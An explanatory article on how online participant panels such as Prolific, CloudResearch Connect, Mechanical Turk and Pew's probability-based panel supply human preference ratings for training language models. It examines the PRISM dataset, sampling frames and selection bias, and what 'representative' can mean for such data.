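# Online participant panels for AI feedback: sampling frames and the limits of representativeness

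## How online panels supply human feedback for AI models

Companies that build chatbots and other large language models train them partly on human judgement. They show people, called raters, several responses to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and use this preference data to steer the model. Some raters work for labelling vendors, companies that recruit and manage contractors to produce training data. Others, especially in academic research, come from online panels, which are pools of people who have registered to answer surveys or do short tasks for pay. A panel can supply a thousand raters within a week, with their age, sex and country already on file. How those raters came to be in the sample determines whether researchers can describe the results as what Americans, or people around the world, want from AI, as they are tempted to do.

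### From a rating to a model's behaviour

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) documents one such collection in unusual detail. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay registered users to take part in studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, then talked with some of 21 language models. The instructions asked for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected the participant's values, and two on an issue that people in their community or country disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening prompt. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the top-scoring model continued the conversation. The study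 produced 8,011 conversations.

Kirk and colleagues believed their PRISM dataset was the first to link preference ratings to a detailed survey of the people who gave them. They also published recruitment figures for each country, so readers can follow the sample from start to finish. PRISM's 21 models date from 2023, and later datasets include Community Alignment, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents.

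The usual name for training on such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain it with a single PRISM exchange. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. From many pairs like this one, developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$. The standard formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

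$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices in the data as closely as possible. Developers then tune the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, tune the chatbot directly on the same ratings, without a separate reward model.

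The formula has no term for who the rater is. It treats all choices as noisy readings of one shared scale, so the scores depend on who is in the rater pool. Tuning can then magnify the majority's preference. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a direct answer to a cautious one. The score gap that reproduces this share is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At the exact optimum of the tuning objective, the model's odds of giving the direct answer equal its old odds multiplied by $e^{0.85/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\tau$ at 0.1, a model that used to give the two answers equally often now gives the direct one more than 99.9% of the time. If the raters had split evenly, tuning would have left the odds unchanged. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still make a model almost always give the answer that a modest majority of raters preferred.

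This matters because people judge differently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists culture, demographics, expertise, fatigue and the wording of instructions among the influences on people's judgements, and notes that some tasks have no single correct preference. In PRISM, model rankings shifted with the raters' region. One model fell four places among participants in the United States, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. These shifts may partly reflect noise, because PRISM had only 118 participants born in Africa, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were noisy.

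They also simulated letting small groups from the US sample pick their favourite model, and measured how well that pick suited everyone else. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole US sample less well than those chosen by groups of 100 drawn from all of it. Groups of 100 White participants chose models that suited the population slightly better on average than mixed groups' choices did, but suited non-White participants less well. The simulation compared finished models and did not test the effect of feedback on training. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) studied training on a simpler task, detecting offensive language, and found that models performed less well when their labels came from unrepresentative raters.

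Some rating tasks don't need a representative sample. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority because they represent a wider public. Any claim that raters speak for a country depends on their having the third role.

### From a population to usable data

Collecting human feedback through an online panel involves five groups of people, each usually smaller than the one before. The target population is the set of people whose preferences the data are meant to describe, such as all adults in Germany. The sampling frame is the list or pool from which researchers can draw participants. The other three groups are the people they invite, the people who complete the task, and the people whose answers pass quality checks and enter the training data.

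An online panel's sampling frame is the list of people who have signed up, so it excludes people without internet access and the much larger number who have never joined. Coverage error arises when the excluded people differ from those on the list in what the study measures. Drawing a larger sample from the same frame does not reduce this error.

Invitations narrow the pool again. Researchers may screen by language, country or device, and even a random draw can turn out lopsided by chance. Participants then choose whether to take part. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) report inviting 6,032 German residents who were fluent in German through Prolific in the first week of June 2026. Of these, 1,260 started the survey and 1,201 finished it; 45 left early and 14 ran out of time. The researchers opened only about 300 places at each of four times of day and week, so while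 some of the people who didn't start had declined, others probably never saw the invitation before the places filled. Either way, the sample leans towards people who check the site often.

Selection bias arises when participants differ from non-participants in the thing under study. Romberg and colleagues asked their respondents whether they would join a panel in which people and language models both supply answers. Those likely to join viewed AI more favourably, averaging 3.63 on an attitude scale against 3.13 for those unlikely to. These were stated intentions from people who had already agreed to one survey, so the result does not directly cover those who ignored the invitation. It still raises a problem for recruiting AI raters, since the people most willing to do the work may be those who already view AI favourably.

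A low response rate does not prove bias. Brown, Low and colleagues (2017) point out in *GSR quota sampling guidance*, written for British government researchers, that many studies find only a weak link between response rates and bias. Bias arises when people's reasons for not responding are related to what the survey measures. In their example, people with mental illness are less likely to complete a survey about mental illness, so the survey underestimates how common it is, even if it balances men and women.

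The last step is to filter completed answers down to usable ones, which can change the result. The Community Alignment project removed more than 350 raters who had failed several quality or performance checks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the raters whose answers were most inconsistent, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that current practice treats noise as preference. Whoever sets the threshold for removing raters also influences whose preferences count.

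### Opt-in and probability-based panels

Panels differ most in how people enter the sampling frame. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, perhaps after seeing an advertisement or a website that offers rewards. Slides for the National Academies (2024) show that banner ads, mobile apps and partner networks can supply people to panels and routing software, which then send them to whichever surveys are open. Nobody knows how likely a given member of the public was to end up in the sample.

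A probability-based panel starts from a near-complete list of the population, such as residential addresses. The organisers invite people drawn at random from this list, and nobody else can join. Because the organisers know the chance of selection, they can generalise from the sample to the population. As Brown and colleagues explain, if a certain kind of person has a one in ten chance of selection, the answers of each person selected can also represent nine others who were not. Refusals weaken this argument because the organisers know the chance of selecting an address but not the chance that someone there will agree to join.

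Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* tested three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples of Americans against 28 benchmarks, which were trusted outside figures such as government statistics. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Even the best opt-in sample was off by 5.0 points, compared with 3.0 for the worst probability-based panel. Pew runs its own probability-based panel, and it acknowledges that other benchmarks or another weighting scheme might alter the comparison. All three probability-based panels also overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because people who agree to join panels are more likely to vote.

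Research Live reported in 2010, in *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*, that a taskforce of the American Association for Public Opinion Research had told researchers to avoid claiming "representativeness" for opt-in samples. Preference data for AI still come largely from opt-in sources. Gallup (2026), in a side-by-side comparison, lists a lower cost per survey as the opt-in sample's advantage, and asking people for an hour of live conversation with chatbots is already expensive. Prolific is an opt-in source, so the PRISM participants discussed below volunteered twice, once for the site and once for the study.

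### Three meanings of "representative"

The word itself causes much of the trouble. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace it back to the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed that a sample could be an "approximate miniature" of a nation, and they find that it has never settled on one sense. Three senses matter for preference data:

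- **Variety:** the sample includes many kinds of people.
- **Demographic match:** groups such as women or the over-65s make up the same share of the sample as of the population.
- **Accuracy:** the sample's answers match those the whole population would give.

When researchers call a dataset representative of Britain, they have usually matched its participants to the population on demographics, often only age, sex and ethnicity. People who hear the
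 term will probably assume that the data are also accurate.

The two can differ widely, as in an invented town where raters choose between a direct answer and a cautious one. Frequent chatbot users mostly prefer the direct answer and are much more likely to join the panel. Suppose the proportions below hold within every age group and for both sexes.

| | Share of the town | Share of the panel | Prefer the direct answer |
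|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent chatbot users | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 20% | 30% |

The researchers match the panel exactly to the town's census on age and sex. In the town, 50% prefer the direct answer (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30%), but in the panel, 70% do (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%). Adjusting for age and sex cannot remove this difference, because every age and sex group in the panel has the same excess of chatbot users. In the earlier calculation, a 70% majority led a model to give the direct answer nearly every time. Here it would do so for a town that is evenly split.

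Matching works when the characteristics that researchers can match are closely related to what they want to measure. Chasalow and Levy repeat a teaching example in which researchers estimate the average length of people's right arms by choosing people whose left arms are of average length. Age and sex are much less closely related to what someone wants from a chatbot. A sample can also be accurate on one question and badly wrong on another, even after weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others' to bring the sample closer to the population. Pew's weighted opt-in samples were close on the 2020 vote shares but still overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 percentage points on average.

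### PRISM along the chain

PRISM had no single target population. Kirk and colleagues wanted demographic depth within Britain and the United States, so they bought samples there that Prolific matches to a simplified census. For the rest of the world they wanted breadth, so they spread participant places across countries and balanced the sexes where they could.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Prolific participants fluent in English, in the countries studied | 111,572 |
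| Of these, living in the country of their birth | 100,585 |
| Completed the survey | 1,500 |
| Also held conversations with models | 1,396 |
| In the balanced subset used to rank models | 1,246 |

The table's first row already excludes the largest group, the billions of people who are not on Prolific or do not speak fluent English, and no count records them. Of the eligible people in the frame, about seven in ten lived in Britain or the United States, and all those in Africa lived in South Africa. Kirk and colleagues added the birthplace rule to keep expatriates from standing in for locals, but 12% of participants later gave different countries of birth and residence, which suggests that a panel's stored profiles can be wrong or out of date. The task also ran only on a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who goes online solely by phone.

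Participants then selected themselves into a task that paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average. Of those who completed the survey, 104 contributed no conversations. The balanced subset excluded another 150 because it required at least one conversation of each type, and some participants had misread the instructions, lost count or run into technical faults. Two cyberattacks on the website during collection added to these problems.

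PRISM's participants were more varied than those in the early feedback datasets its creators compared it with, one of which drew most of its ratings from 28 people, all in the United States. Even so, 65% of PRISM's participants were White and 59% had a university degree. It attempted a demographic match in only two countries. Its accuracy is harder to judge because the ratings have no direct benchmark. No census or government survey records which chatbot answers British or American people prefer.

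## Deciding whose preferences the sample should represent

Researchers must define the population a sample should represent before they can tell who is missing from it. Halpern and Micha (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a model of preferences has to generalize from the people who rated responses to a wider population who did not. The term "human values" does not specify that wider population.

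*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes whose preferences shaped the model. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied the human judgements. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had joined through a waitlist that began with the company's employees. OpenAI did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and it said that the customers' users and the wider public also had a stake.

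### Five candidate populations

A product's current users have an obvious claim to be represented, since they deal with the model's behaviour every day. They are also easy to reach. *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes the feedback buttons in chat products as the main way the public now influences development. People who don't use the product can't give feedback this way, and they differ from users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, including 61% of those under 30 but only 19% of those aged 65 and over. A sample that matched the census on age would therefore contain too many older people to represent ChatGPT's users.

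A developer sampling from its own users must also choose whether to sample messages or accounts. Sampling messages at random gives heavy users more influence, while sampling accounts gives each user the same chance of selection. Quartz reports that, among ChatGPT users who gave their age, those aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half the messages. The usage data in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) are also incomplete, because they cover only individual plans and leave out people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account.

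Likely users are a better target if the model will serve people who do not use it yet. The share of Americans aged 50 to 64 who use ChatGPT rose from 13% in 2023 to 37% in 2026, although part of the rise may be due to a change Pew made to its question in the last year. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* found that, among users it could classify by first name, the share with typically feminine names grew from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports further broadening by age, gender and country. Preference data from the users of 2023 would therefore describe a noticeably different group from later users. Some people may also stay away because the product suits them badly, and a developer who asks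 only current users will never find out why. But nobody has a list of future users, so this target depends on a forecast.

A country's adults are easier to define, and a census records their composition. They are the natural choice when a developer or government wants to claim public backing. Most American adults do not use ChatGPT, and this target includes them. Some of them may have little basis for choosing between two chatbot answers, but a sample without them represents only users.

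The broadest population a sample could represent is everyone the system affects. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues call this the stakeholder population in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They suggest querying a smaller group whose feedback would produce roughly the same model as feedback from everyone, and note that small children and animals might need someone to speak for them. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that labellers on contentious tasks should include members of the groups a model will affect. Twenty-one of its own labellers answered a voluntary survey, and these respondents were disproportionately White and American.

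One argument for asking those affected is that the resulting behaviour will be better for them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines this argument and a related one from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. Supporters of rule by experts can reply that the theorem applies to a jury of experts too. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is doubtful when people choose between a warm tone and a brisk one.

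If a developer offers one model almost everywhere and sees no reason for one country to decide for the rest, the target population is all adults in the world, which is also the hardest to reach.

| Target population | Who counts as missing from an online panel |
|---|---|
| A product's current users | Users who have not joined the panel |
| Its likely users | People who will start using it later |
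| A country's adults | Residents who are offline, or online but not on the panel |
| Everyone affected | Children, and people affected by what others do with the system |
| All adults in the world | Adults in countries or languages the panel does not cover |

A 70-year-old in Ohio who has never opened a chatbot is outside the first target population, may belong to the second, and belongs to the other three. If the panel misses her, its coverage of those three has a gap.

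### An average, a spread or a figure for each group

Researchers also need to decide what they want to know about the population. Ordinary training on pooled ratings fits a model to something close to the average preference, which may be enough where people largely agree. When PRISM participants rated how important it was for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, the average scores were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little variation. For reflecting the participant's own values, the average was 54 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 26. Kirk and colleagues report a roughly bell-shaped distribution for these scores, which would put about a third of participants below 28 or above 80. A developer who knew only the average would not know that some people cared a great deal and others hardly cared.

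*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people define apparently shared values such as truthfulness in conflicting ways, and that they openly disagree about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safeguards should be.

A sample that mirrors the population draws most of its comparisons from the largest groups, so getting a reliable figure for each subgroup requires a different sample. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They aimed for similar numbers of comparisons in each of 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and later adjusted the overall ranking to census proportions.

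With this design, they found that rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to samples like these and has a commercial interest in showing that sampling matters. The researchers have released the data, so others can check the result.

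Two groups of people can favour opposite models when comparing the same pair. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculates how often this happens and reports substantial variation in votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models.

Sometimes the aim is to give some people more influence than others. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) allows for a jury that represents a country or one that deliberately amplifies particular perspectives. One reason to amplify some perspectives, given in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, is that when a text mainly affects a minority group, its members' preferences may deserve more weight than the average labeller's.

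### How precise a sample can be

For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ prefer one response, the 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within this margin of the population's true figure. The margin is widest when preferences split evenly.

| People in the sample | Margin for a 50% preference | Margin for the difference between two groups of this size |
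|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| 300 | ±5.7 points | ±8.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 3,000 | ±1.8 points | ±2.5 points |

A national sample of 1,000 people gives fairly precise estimates for the country as a whole, but if it includes 100 people from an ethnic minority, the margin of error for that minority is still 9.8 percentage points. The relevant sample size is the number of people rather than the number of ratings, because 20 ratings from one person carry less information about a population than one rating from each of 20 people.

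These margins assume random sampling, which an opt-in panel does not provide, and they cover only error due to chance. In the invented town from the previous section, a panel of 3,000 would show 70% support for the direct answer, with a margin of less than 2 points, even though the true figure was 50%.

Ranking many models takes more people than estimating one preference. PRISM's 21 models form 210 possible pairs. A random group of 100 participants supplied about 2,835 comparisons, or about 14 per pair, which gives a margin of error of about 26 points for any one pair. The full balanced subset of 1,246 people supplied about 168 per pair. The ranking method reduces the uncertainty by pooling information across pairs, but with 100 people almost any of the top ten models could still come first, and with ten people nearly any of the 21 could rank highly.

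This noise makes the regional shifts in PRISM's rankings harder to interpret, including the seven-place fall of Meta's Llama 7B in Asia. Rankings also depended on the subject of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics and poorly when participants could discuss anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If people in two regions raise different subjects, their rankings can differ even when they would judge the same answer alike. However, Kirk and colleagues found that people also disagreed about replies to identical prompts, so subject matter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

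### When one group chooses for everyone

PRISM's third case study simulated small groups picking a model for everyone else. Kirk and colleagues used this simulation in place of an ideal experiment, which would train a separate model on each group's feedback.

The researchers formed the groups in seven ways. In four, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from PRISM's census-matched US sample. In the other three, they drew 100 people from only men, only White participants, or only those aged 45 and over. Each group selected the model with the highest average rating among its members. The researchers then calculated how well that model would suit the whole US sample and, separately, participants who were not male, those who were not White, and those under 45. Repeating the draws showed how much the outcome depended on which individuals were drawn.

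They measured how well a model suited people, which they called welfare, in two ways. The first was the average score people gave the model's opening answers on the 100-point slider. This treats one person's 70 as equal to another's, although some people may score more generously. The second avoids this assumption. It calculates the share of each participant's conversations featuring the model in which they rated it highest, then averages those shares across participants. Both measures gave broadly similar results.

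Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population worse. Groups of 100 drawn from everyone were less likely than groups of ten to choose a model that fell below any given minimum level of welfare. Narrow groups tended to choose badly for the people they left out.

White groups chose slightly better than mixed groups for the US average but worse for non-White participants. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose 70% of a population is White, and White people rate model A one point above model B, while everyone else rates it two points below. Model A leads by only 0.1 points overall (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2), so a mixed group of 100 will often miss the lead and choose B. In a White group the lead is a full point, so the group chooses A more reliably. This slightly raises the average, but everyone else more often gets the model they rate lower. It is unclear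 whether this happened in PRISM, but the possibility is a reason to report results for each group alongside the average.

No choice of group could have satisfied most people most of the time. On the second measure, the best model among US participants was the participant's top choice in 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually against three others. Picking at random from four models would give 25%. The figure could only be lower if the model faced all 20 rivals at once. One participant could prefer different models in different conversations, so the 45% is not the share of Americans who had the same favourite.

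The results held up when Kirk and colleagues repeated the analysis for Britain and when they estimated the ratings that participants had not given. The main limitation remains that the choosers and the people affected came from the same few hundred Prolific participants. If Prolific users like blunt answers more than other Americans do, the experiment would not reveal it, because both groups would share that taste. Part of the advantage of large groups also follows from the design, because as random groups grow, their favourite must approach the model that scores best in the sample they came from. The experiment compares ways of choosing within a panel, so it cannot show how well the panel's choice would suit people outside it.

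Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, ran a version of the missing training experiment. They chose US adults as their target population and selected 145 PRISM raters by lottery so that the group roughly matched it on seven characteristics, including religion and education. They then trained small Llama models on those raters' preferences and judged the models against 75 principles from a separate, representative US panel. These models ranked above models trained on all of PRISM's raters. This suggests that the choice of raters can affect a trained model's behaviour, although the main experiments used only one draw of 145 people. The lottery also drew from PRISM's worldwide pool, so some of the raters representing US adults came from other countries.

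## Choosing where to recruit participants

The 145 PRISM raters chosen by lottery to represent US adults could only come from the people Prolific had supplied. Quotas and weighting can't add people who are missing from that pool either.

Researchers can recruit participants from four kinds of source. Research marketplaces, such as Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, let researchers post studies for registered members to take up. Survey companies such as YouGov, Ipsos and Dynata keep panels of people who answer questionnaires, and exchanges such as Cint connect buyers to many panels at once. The other two kinds are labelling vendors, such as Scale AI and Surge AI, and probability-based panels. Amazon Mechanical Turk, long a standard place to hire online workers, closed on 30 September 2026.

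### Research marketplaces

Prolific gives researchers a list of 37 countries whose adult residents may join. The list includes most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and a few others such as Brazil and South Africa. Prolific's list for participants leaves out South Africa, and neither list includes India, Egypt or Vietnam, which are among 11 new countries Prolific has announced. A researcher who needs participants from a particular country should therefore check how many active ones Prolific has there before designing the study.

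In June 2026 Prolific had more than 350,000 members who had been active in the previous 90 days, according to its monthly bulletin, *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026). Over 134,000 were in the United States, 58,000 in Britain and 16,900 in Canada, so about 60% of the pool was in these three countries. Spain had about 6,500 and Mexico about 5,000. Prolific has also advertised "over 1,000 active participants across Asia-Pacific", where more than half of the world's people live, as a resource for globally representative research.

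Most members hear about Prolific by word of mouth, including on social media. New members must pass an identity check and tests of attention and comprehension before they see any studies, and Prolific has added periodic video identity checks. Researchers can filter members by profile answers such as age, country and occupation. Identity checks help show that an account belongs to a real person, but they do not make the members resemble the public.

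Connect, which the American company CloudResearch launched in 2022, is smaller. CloudResearch describes a pool of "tens of thousands" and says in its FAQ that members must be adults in the United States. However, Hartman (2023) announced in *Connect's Global Expansion* that Connect was opening to Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand. All six countries have English-speaking majorities.

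Applicants to Connect upload a government identity document, complete a short survey and wait up to 30 days for a decision, according to CloudResearch's *Welcome to Connect!* Researchers never see the documents, but they can select participants by characteristics such as politics or social media use. CloudResearch says its vetting does not skew the demographics of its samples. It gives rejected applicants no reasons and allows no appeal, so outsiders would struggle to check whether it rejects some kinds of people more than others. CloudResearch's *Connect for Researchers* says the company continues to monitor members' behaviour and devices after admitting them.

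### Who is there when the study opens

A marketplace's membership figure is a poor guide to who will see a given study. If a researcher sets no filters, Prolific makes the study available to everyone and uses an algorithm to distribute access, but places go to whoever with access claims them first. Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* warns that the company cannot guarantee the demographics of the resulting sample. Connect emails some eligible members and shows the study to others who log in. CloudResearch says that a study of 500 people typically fills within one or two hours. When a study fills this quickly, its sampling frame is in practice the people active during those hours.

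Offering a study to whoever logs in that day favours frequent users. Suppose a panel has 10,000 members, of whom 1,000 log in every day and 9,000 log in on one day in 30. On a typical day, all 1,000 daily users and about 300 of the others log in, so a tenth of the members make up 77% of the people who could take the study. Spreading the places over a week would hardly help, because each day would bring a similar mix. Reserving places for randomly chosen members would help more, but it would take longer.

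Mechanical Turk was an extreme case. *Replication* (Tang, Birrell and Lerner, 2022) cites earlier research which found that highly active workers completed many tasks before others could reach them, leaving an effective population of about 7,000. Mint reports that the service had more than 500,000 workers at one point. The figures come from different times and measure different things, but they suggest that a count of registered workers can greatly overstate how many people a study can reach.

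Prolific's *How are studies distributed* says that members who have completed many studies recently may temporarily receive fewer invitations. Researchers can also exclude anyone who has completed more than a chosen number of studies. Even so, experienced participants are probably common. *Prolific in 2025* (Sinha, 2025) reports that members spent over 8 million hours on studies and tasks that year, or about 36 hours for each of the 220,000 people Prolific counted as active in March 2026. This average is rough because more people may have taken part over the year, and it doesn't show how unevenly the hours were distributed.

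Practice affects how people rate chatbots. Someone who has compared hundreds of responses may spot an invented fact faster than a newcomer, or may have grown tired of a style that newcomers like. Researchers can record how many studies each participant has done before and check whether experienced participants and newcomers have different preferences.

### When the pool changes

In July 2021, a teenager named Sarah Frank posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific as a way to earn money, and it drew more than 4 million views. Prolific's own account, *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021), reports that about 30,000 people signed up, many of them women in their twenties. A co-founder of Prolific said, in remarks that Futurism repeated, that women's share of responses rose from about 50% to as much as 75% for a few days. He estimated that the influx had disrupted about a third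 of the studies then active, but thought researchers could salvage the vast majority, according to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021).

A member of a Stanford laboratory reported that Prolific's US pool had grown from 40,000 to 80,000, and that women made up perhaps 85% of participants in many of the laboratory's studies. That increase is larger than Prolific's count of new sign-ups, so the two figures may measure different things. Either way, two studies with identical instructions could have drawn very different samples if they ran a few weeks apart.

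Until then, Prolific had not balanced the demographics of its samples unless a researcher set filters. It credited its fees to researchers whose samples were less than a quarter male, temporarily made its representative samples free, and let researchers filter participants by the date they joined. Charalambides warned that excluding newcomers could leave a sample of more experienced participants.

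Researchers noticed the problem because they could see participants' age and sex. They would be much less likely to notice if a popular video about earning money by training chatbots brought in many AI enthusiasts.

Ordinary growth can change a pool on a similar scale. Osbourne reported that Prolific's active membership rose from 220,000 in March 2026 to 245,000 in April, and Prolific's *What's New* put it at 290,000 in May. It was over 350,000 in June and over 330,000 partway through July, according to a later bulletin by Osbourne. US membership grew by 24% in June, or about 26,000 people, which is close to the number who signed up after the TikTok video. The totals do not show whether the newcomers resembled existing members. Anyone collecting preference data in several rounds should therefore compare the participants in each round before treating a change in the ratings as a change in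 public opinion.

### Survey panels and exchanges

Survey panels also rely on volunteers, but they can give the organiser more control over who answers. YouGov, for example, selects people from its panel and invites them to a particular survey, so members cannot pick it from a list. This reduces the advantage of people who are always online.

The distinction between survey panels and marketplaces is becoming less clear. For example, Dynata has launched a self-service platform where customers can buy access to its respondents directly (Dynata, 2026).

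Exchanges have greater reach. CloudResearch's exchange, Prime Panels, draws on tens of millions of people a year through other companies' panels and offers samples in 19 countries. Researchers can use screening questions at the start of a survey to turn away people who do not fit. CloudResearch handles recruitment, vetting and invitations itself on Connect, but it does not control the whole process on Prime Panels, where the supplying companies decide how to pay participants. A researcher buying from any exchange should ask which panels supplied the sample, how each one recruits and checks its members, and whether the mix will stay the same in a later round.

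One person can also belong to several panels. CloudResearch estimates that Connect and Mechanical Turk shared less than 15% of their participants, and says the overlap between other platforms is similar. It advises against running the same study on several platforms at once, because someone could take part twice and count as two people.

Exchanges may also deliver poorer data. Osbourne reports that a comparison of 13 online panels, with 5,200 participants in total, found significantly higher data quality on panels that recruit directly than on exchanges or on panels that mix their own members with other suppliers'. Prolific has an interest in this result because it recruits directly, and one of its researchers has presented the study at conferences. High data quality would not make a panel representative, since attentive participants can still want different things from the rest of the public.

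### Probability-based panels

The American Trends Panel, run by Pew Research Center, has more than 10,000 members, all adults in the United States. Pew originally recruited members at the end of telephone surveys that dialled random numbers, and switched to recruiting from randomly selected addresses in 2018. It gives tablets to members without internet access so that they can take part.

Pew selects some of its panel members for each survey and weights their answers. Because it has years of answers from the same people, it can also compare those who respond to a survey with those who don't.

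Probability-based panels are the best available source for describing a country's adults, but most cover a single country, and few members of a small minority may be available for any one survey. A panel built for short questionnaires may also be poorly suited to an hour of conversation with chatbots. Researchers could instead ask members of a probability-based panel to make a few comparisons between chatbot responses, then use the answers to check a larger set of ratings from a marketplace.

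### Mechanical Turk and its closure

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, in 2005. Customers posted small jobs, often for a few cents each, and registered workers chose which to do. The jobs included surveys, transcription, content moderation and data labelling for AI. MTurk workers labelled ImageNet, the image collection behind much early deep learning research. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that MTurk's workers lived in more than 200 countries and that some, including her, relied on it as a full-time job.

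Amazon began promoting MTurk in 2018 as a source of labels for machine learning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. By then, rivals were drawing workers away. Confidence in the data also suffered. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland found that up to 46% of workers had used AI models to complete tasks. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026. On 25 August, it gave workers and customers about a month's notice that the whole service would close.

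MTurk closed permanently on 30 September (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Its workers are also no longer available through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services that companies use to label data and review the output of AI models. Former customers can see their transaction history until 28 January 2027, so researchers who need those records to document an old dataset will need to download them before then.

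Datasets built on MTurk remain usable, but researchers can no longer contact the workers through the platform. If the original researchers never asked the workers about their age, education or country, that information is probably lost. The loss matters most for datasets of subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is offensive.

Repeating an MTurk study now means recruiting participants from another platform. If the new result differs from the old one, the cause could be the new platform, the years that have passed or chance. Before MTurk's closure, researchers could have measured the effect of the platform by running the same task on both at once.

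Even studies repeated on MTurk drew on a different pool of workers. A study using data from 2013 to 2017 found that MTurk workers' answers about privacy and security were broadly representative of Americans who were under 50 or had some college education. Tang and colleagues tried to reproduce this result in 2022 and could not.

### The same questions on MTurk, Prolific and a Pew panel

Tang and colleagues took 30 questions about privacy and security from a Pew survey of 4,272 members of the American Trends Panel. In February 2022 they put the questions to 800 people on MTurk and two separate groups of 800 on Prolific. One Prolific group had equal numbers of men and women. The other was a representative sample, which Prolific matched to the US census on age, sex and ethnicity.

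They measured how far each set of answers was from Pew's using total variation distance. If $p_i$ is the share of one sample choosing answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the other, the distance is:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

On one factual question, 62.6% of Pew's respondents answered correctly, 9.3% answered wrongly and 28.2% were not sure. In the gender-balanced Prolific sample, the figures were 86.6%, 2.8% and 10.6%. The differences are 24.0, 6.5 and 17.6 points. Half their sum, about 24 points, is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the two samples to match.

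| Type of question | MTurk, all answers | MTurk, after filtering and weighting | Prolific representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, mainly social media use | 41 | 30 | 22 |
| Experiences | 27 | 9 | 7 |
| Knowledge | 30 | 22 | 23 |
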